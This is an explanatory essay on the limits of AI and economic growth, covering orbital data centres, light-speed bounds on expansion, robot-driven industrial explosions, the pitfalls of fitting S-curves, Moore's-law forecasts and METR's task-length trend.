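A satellite that runs on its own solar power adds almost no heat to the Earth and needs no grid connection. In the right orbit, it is in sunlight nearly all the time. Early in 2026, SpaceX applied for regulatory approval to launch a constellation of AI data centres and said a main motive was to capture far more of the Sun's energy. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works at the rocket company Blue Origin, wrote in April 2026 that other technology companies and start-ups were also drafting plans.

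Cooling chips in orbit takes large equipment, although it has been described as free. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it from flat panels. A radiator at 60 °C gives off about 1,250 watts per square metre if both sides face empty space. One gigawatt of chips would therefore need 0.8 square kilometres of radiators, plus pipes to bring the heat to them. It would also need 2.9 square kilometres of solar panels if they convert a quarter of the light. Physics allows this, but no one has built anything close to that size in orbit.

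Cost is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the panels, radiators and servers together weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt. At $1,000 per kilogram, less than rockets charged in the mid-2020s, launching them would cost $20,000 per kilowatt. Five years of electricity on the ground costs between $2,650 per kilowatt from a cheap grid and $8,750 from on-site gas turbines. For launch to cost less than that electricity, its price would have to fall below about $130 to $440 per kilogram, even if the space hardware cost no more than the ground version. Repairs would also be harder in orbit. Orbit makes more sense for a company that can't get power on Earth at any price and would otherwise leave expensive chips idle. Some companies may soon be in that position.

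In the very long run, computing in space could also take less energy per erased bit, because a shaded computer far from the Sun could run cold without a refrigerator. But the heat a radiator emits per unit area is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. A computer at 30 K would use a tenth as much energy per erased bit as one at 300 K, but would need 1,000 times the radiator area to erase bits at the same rate.

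### Why no exponential can outrun light

After capturing the Sun's whole output, a civilisation could grow only by reaching other stars. If it spreads in all directions at the speed of light c, then after t years it has reached a sphere of volume

V = (4/3)π(ct)³

The volume of a sphere expanding at the speed of light, c, grows at a relative rate of 3/t, where t is the time since expansion began. That is 30 percent a year after 10 years, 3 percent after 100 years, and 0.3 percent after 1,000 years. Exponential growth has a constant relative rate r, so the volume grows more slowly than the exponential once the sphere's radius exceeds 3c/r.

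If energy use grows at 15 percent a year, that radius is 20 light years. By the figures of Nachtrieb and Smith, a sphere of that size gives off about 130 times as much light as the Sun, which adds seven doublings to the previous 44. From then on, even expansion at the speed of light is too slow:

| Years after the radius reaches 20 light years | Radius in light years | Growth in reachable volume | Growth needed to keep up 15% a year |
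|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 8-fold | 20-fold |
| 80 | 100 | 125-fold | 160,000-fold |
| 180 | 200 | 1,000-fold | 530 billion-fold |

Slower growth only postpones the end of exponential growth. At 2.3 percent a year, the radius is 130 light years. For an economy that doubles every year, it is 4.3 light years, about the distance to the nearest star, so growth that fast would have to end almost as soon as the economy expanded beyond the solar system. Better chips and software can't prevent this, because their gains are also finite. The civilisation could keep growing for a very long time, but only polynomially.

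### Robots that build robots

Whether AI approaches these ceilings depends on how fast people or machines can build the equipment. Today new factories need human workers, so the supply of workers limits how fast industry can grow. If AI could do any human job and also control robots, machines could build more machines without waiting for people. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* divides this feedback loop into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Finally, very small machines build things atom by atom.

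The shortest doubling time depends on how long equipment takes to produce its own replacement. If machines worth $1 billion make $700 million of new machines a year, after repairs, and all the new machines are used to make more, the stock doubles about once a year. The calculation has to include the mines, power stations and chip factories that supply the machines.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated this for the whole American economy, using government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and related tables of their equipment. Binder replaced human labour with robots and computer chips and found the mix of industries that could reproduce itself fastest. That mix doubled its output about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The cost of the robots hardly matters, because a $30,000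 robot that works day and night in place of people paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. Most of the acceleration comes from reinvestment, because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months.

The slowest-growing essential industry limits how fast the rest can grow. If solar panels and the equipment behind them take 1.6 years to produce enough electricity to build their own replacements, the power supply can't double in less than about 13 months, however fast everything else grows. Binder found that a solar design could double in weeks by using plastic film panels. These last only about a year, but they take so little material that the system generates the energy used to make it in about ten days. With power growing that fast, robots, vehicles or chips would probably limit growth instead.

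Starting from today's economy would take longer, because it makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots or machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. If total energy use followed the same path and then doubled every one to two years, it would reach the 6 °C threshold for waste heat 13 to 20 years after AI became able to do all human work.

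One commenter on the first part of Binder's series thought that advanced chip factories could limit growth because they are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that they make up only a small share of the equipment, so an economy could compensate by building more of them in advance. The memory shortage of 2026 supports the commenter's view, at least for the first few doublings, because even rich buyers had to wait for new factories. In an economy that doubles every year, a factory that takes two years to build must be planned for four times the demand at the start of construction.

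Binder also assumes that AI able to do all human work arrives, which he doesn't think is close, and that governments don't stop the robots. He thinks any ban would be hard to maintain, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but showed "very little about its likelihood."

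### Endless growth and very large growth

Murphy, like Nachtrieb and Smith, uses these ceilings to argue that exponential growth is a temporary phase. Murphy extends the argument to an economy that grows only through better services and efficiency while its use of energy and materials stays fixed. If such an economy grew tenfold a century, and half of it depended on physical resources at the start, that share would fall to 5 percent after one century and 0.5 percent after two. Food and energy would become almost free, and one person could afford to buy up the whole supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that growth in the rest of the economy has to end as well. Efficiency doesn't change this, since it also has ceilings. LED lamps, for example, are already within a factor of three of the physical limit for white light.

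The same limits look less restrictive over the next ten or twenty years. Forethought assumes that training compute rose by a little under four orders of magnitude between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a page, and GPT-4, which could pass many professional exams. If half of the 23 orders of magnitude available on Earth turned out to be unreachable, about 11.5 would remain, roughly three times as many as between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

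Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 percent chance that, once AI does all AI research, software improvements alone would produce more than three years of progress at the recent pace in less than one year, and a 20 percent chance that they would produce more than ten. They assume that AI researchers can partly make up for a fixed number of chips, but this is disputed. Even the lowest software limit in their range allows a million-fold gain in effective compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimate they cite, thinks such a gain might allow 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast.

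## Can past data show when a curve will bend?

AI is so far below its long-run ceilings that they barely affect its growth figures. The same is true of any quantity far below its ceiling, so past growth alone can seldom show when a slowdown will come. Forecasters who fitted S-shaped curves to oil production, epidemics and AI have often predicted slowdowns that came much later or haven't come yet. Rising prices, longer waits for equipment and falling returns can give earlier warning. In late 2026, AI showed rising prices and longer waits, but no clear fall in returns.

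### Why a distant ceiling is invisible

On a logistic curve, growth is 1 percent slower than a pure exponential when the ceiling is 100 times the present level, and 10 percent slower when it is ten times the present level. A quantity that would otherwise double in a year grows about 1.99-fold in the first case and 1.87-fold in the second. AI data are much too rough to show such differences. For example, Epoch AI's estimate for the growth of the largest data centre ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

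A small simulation shows how little the early data reveal. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles every year at first and has a true ceiling of 1,000. Someone measures it in years 0 to 4, with errors of up to 8 percent, and gets 1.05, 1.84, 4.23, 8.18 and 14.7. On a logistic curve with ceiling K, ln(N/(K − N)) rises in a straight line over time, so it is easy to find a good fit for any ceiling:

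| Assumed ceiling | Fitted values, years 0 to 4 | Typical error | Forecast for year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.97, 2.05, 4.22, 8.20, 14.4 | 6.2% | 39 |
| 100 | 1.00, 2.03, 4.06, 7.94, 15.0 | 5.4% | 93 |
| 1,000 | 1.02, 2.02, 3.98, 7.82, 15.3 | 5.8% | 480 |
| None | 1.02, 2.02, 3.97, 7.81, 15.4 | 5.9% | 893 |

All four curves fit the measurements about equally well, but their forecasts for year 10 differ by up to a factor of 23. The curve with a ceiling of 100 fits slightly better than the one with the true ceiling, partly because the last measurement happened to be 7 percent too low.

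In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues ran a similar test 500 times, with five noisy measurements before the curve's midpoint and a true ceiling of 1. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the correct growth rate. These averages make the method look better than it is, because the researchers considered only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. They also note that any single trial is far more uncertain.

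Real growth also may not follow the logistic equation. A factory running at 60 percent of capacity can fill orders as promptly as one running at 30 percent, so its sales may not slow until it is near capacity. Sandberg and colleagues show that if growth is purely exponential up to half the ceiling, even unlimited perfect measurements before that point contain no information about where the ceiling is.

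### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

When the data don't determine an S-curve's ceiling, fitting software tends to give a low estimate. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, fitted S-curves flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates of the ceiling tend to be close to twice the current level, with the curve's midpoint near the present. They suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth will slow sharply from early on.

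One paper from July 2020 forecast that COVID-19 would infect about 14 million people in total. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times higher. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. American production did peak in 1970, though fracking later took it past that record. World production was still rising long after 2000.

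*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, adds the example of the IEA's annual outlook, which repeatedly forecast that solar installations would level off while they kept growing. This is a reason for some caution about the IEA's data centre projections too. But the post is a deliberate collection of failures, so it can't show how often S-curve forecasts fail overall.

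S-curves can forecast well a short way past the data. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracked how AI agents' scores rose as they worked on tasks for 12 hours. An S-curve fitted to the average score across 134 tasks during the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining 5.5 hours well. Averaging removed most of the noise, and the forecast covered less than one doubling of the elapsed time, but neither advantage applies to forecasts of AI progress to 2030.

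### How S-curves add up to a long exponential

Suppose one technology improves performance 32-fold over ten years and then stalls, and a second and third each do the same in turn. After 30 years, performance has risen about 33,000-fold, an average of one doubling every two years. Over the full 30 years, the record looks like a single exponential, though each technology followed an S-curve.

Until the early 2000s, computer chips got faster largely because their clock speed, the number of ticks per second, kept rising. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to an article from about 2023 in the magazine Asterisk. Chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage much as transistors shrank, so a faster clock would have made chips too hot. But the number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and designers used the extra ones to do more operations at the same time. They put several processors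 on one chip and developed GPUs that run thousands of calculations in parallel. Someone who correctly predicted in 2003 that clock speeds would soon stall would therefore have been wrong to conclude that computing power would stall too.

The next S-curve doesn't always arrive. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to a lack of economic and political will to develop something faster.

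Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove that when the contributions of a fixed list of technologies multiply, overall growth slows each time one of them levels off. With three equally fast technologies, a quantity that doubles every four months would later double every six, then every twelve, and finally stop growing. Growth stays exponential only if new technologies arrive as fast as old ones level off. Past exponential growth therefore partly reflects how often people invented something new, which the growth rate doesn't explain.

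### How forecasts of the end of Moore's law fared

Whether Moore's law has ended depends on how one defines it. Asterisk reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, while the number that fit on a chip kept growing exponentially. The forecasts also concerned different limits:

| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Optics textbooks: 193-nanometre lasers can't print features below about 69 nanometres | Wrong: chipmakers found a way around the limit |
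| Industry roadmap, about 2014: 10 to 20 more years of Moore's law | Undecided until 2034 |
| Asterisk's memory scenario, about 2023: training compute can grow at most threefold by 2030 | Wrong by 2025 |
| Paolo Gargini, head of the industry's roadmap, about 2023: chip printing reaches its limits around 2029 | Not yet due |

In Asterisk's memory scenario, GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040 if memory kept getting faster at its old, slow rate and developers didn't let training runs spend much longer waiting for it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which used about 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4. The scenario probably failed because each chip added to a cluster brings its own memory, so total memory bandwidth grows with the number of chips. Asterisk did present this as one of several scenarios, and listed better memory and software as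 ways to avoid the delay.

Dettmers's forecast that scaling has one or two years left is another prediction of an early end, though its deadline hasn't passed. Other forecasts have overestimated progress, such as Lloyd's extrapolation that computers would reach the scale of single atoms by about 2020.

### When a test runs out of room

Many AI tests have a top score of 100 percent, so the best scores must level off even if the models keep improving. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, shows how quickly this can happen. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, as thezvi reports in *Fable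 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

A later model can't score above 100 percent on the adapted setup, however much better it is, so the scores will level off because of the test's limit. To find out whether the underlying ability has stopped improving, researchers have to test successive models on problems hard enough that scores can still rise.

METR's time horizon has no fixed top score. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first time human experts on tasks, mostly in programming, and then let a model attempt the same tasks. A model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is roughly

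p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β shows how quickly success falls with length, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the chance is one in three for a task twice as long as h and one in eleven for a task ten times as long. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This doesn't mean that it worked for that long, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

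The time horizon can rise indefinitely, but METR can measure it only if it has enough tasks that models fail. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The uncertainty range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI.

### Curves fitted to the length of AI tasks

METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a logistic curve because, with no slowdown observed, small differences in the data could produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

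In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing. Its squared error was about a twelfth of the exponential fit's.

This comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in raw time, while METR had fitted the logarithm of time. In raw time, a 10 percent error on a two-hour horizon counts as 12 minutes, but a tenfold error on a horizon of a few seconds counts as less than a minute. The last few models therefore largely determined the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

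The fitted curve also implies a ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, and GPT-5, which came out two months after the midpoint, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling should be no more than about four and a half hours. METR published its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on the paper. After a correction in March, the estimate was about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and even the bottom of the uncertainty range was above the implied ceiling. The figures for the two models aren't strictly comparable, because METR (2026) had meanwhile enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

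Ge and colleagues also tried a model with two S-curves, one for basic language ability and one for reasoning. It put the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026 and stayed close to METR's exponential until July, then levelled off. This plateau hadn't appeared by November either. METR updated its measurements that month, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

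The original exponential was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level would have given a horizon of about eight hours by September 2026, a fifth of a working week. Extrapolating the faster growth since 2024 was more accurate. Metavert had projected week-long tasks by late 2026 on that basis, and it projects month-long tasks by mid-2027.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, and said that continued exponential growth was plausible. The title of the conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is a considerably stronger claim. Their point that further growth may depend on new breakthroughs still holds, because a year of faster growth doesn't show where the next breakthrough will come from.

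### How much the task-length trend can show

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, which would bias the growth rate, and the check couldn't rule this out.

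Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Underlying ability could therefore be accelerating even if the time horizon's doubling time stays constant.

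Progress on METR's tasks may not carry over to other work either. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI in its November tests, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This result shows a large gap, but showing a plateau would require repeated tests over time.

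Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with the work AI does inside Google and OpenAI. Models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards. Estimates based on METR's data were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates implied. Part of the difference may come from researchers giving better models harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down the success rate. Even so, the data are a good reason not to treat METR's growth rate as the growth rate of useful work.

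Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. If the count starts in 2019, the AI trend would last about seven more years, with a 22 percent chance of lasting less than two. But the length of tasks AI can complete began doubling faster around 2024. If the count starts then, the best guess is only about two more years, with a 50 percent chance of less than that. The post recommends the rule only as a fallback, and forecasters know a good deal about what limits the supply of chips and power.

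### Signs that come before the bend

A growth curve shows only the total, so it can look smooth while each further step gets harder. For example, the number of transistors per chip kept growing after 2011, but transistors stopped getting cheaper. Rising heat was the warning sign before clock speeds stalled. The power used by desktop processors rose from about 15 watts in the early 1990s to over 100 in 2004, and removing much more heat from a small chip would have been expensive.

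AI's inputs showed similar signs in 2026, with much higher prices for memory and longer waits for transformers. Chip sales showed no statistically significant slowdown that year. If growth in chip sales slows in 2027, the higher prices and longer waits will have preceded the slowdown by about a year.

These signs can also be false alarms. When worried buyers order early, as with gas turbines, the queue can grow even if underlying demand hasn't changed. Prices can jump when demand surges, then fall once new factories open.

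Returns per unit of input are harder to measure, but they help distinguish a shortage from a limit on what AI can do. One rough measure is how many times task length doubles for each tenfold increase in training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. In that time, task length doubled about 2.5 times at the old doubling time of seven months and doubles about 4.3 times at four months, so returns have risen by this measure.

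The calculation leaves out other inputs that have grown, such as the computation that models use while working on a task. It also relies on estimates of training runs that companies no longer describe in detail. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If so, the headline figures overstate how much returns rose there.

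The choice of which output to measure also matters. In OpenAI's 2020 measurements, ten times as much computation reduced a model's prediction error by only about 11 percent. Anyone who judged returns by that figure alone would have expected little from later models.

If task length began to double only every eight months while training compute still grew fivefold a year, each tenfold increase in compute would produce about 2.1 doublings, half as many as now. Task length would still grow exponentially, so the curve would show no ceiling despite the lower returns.
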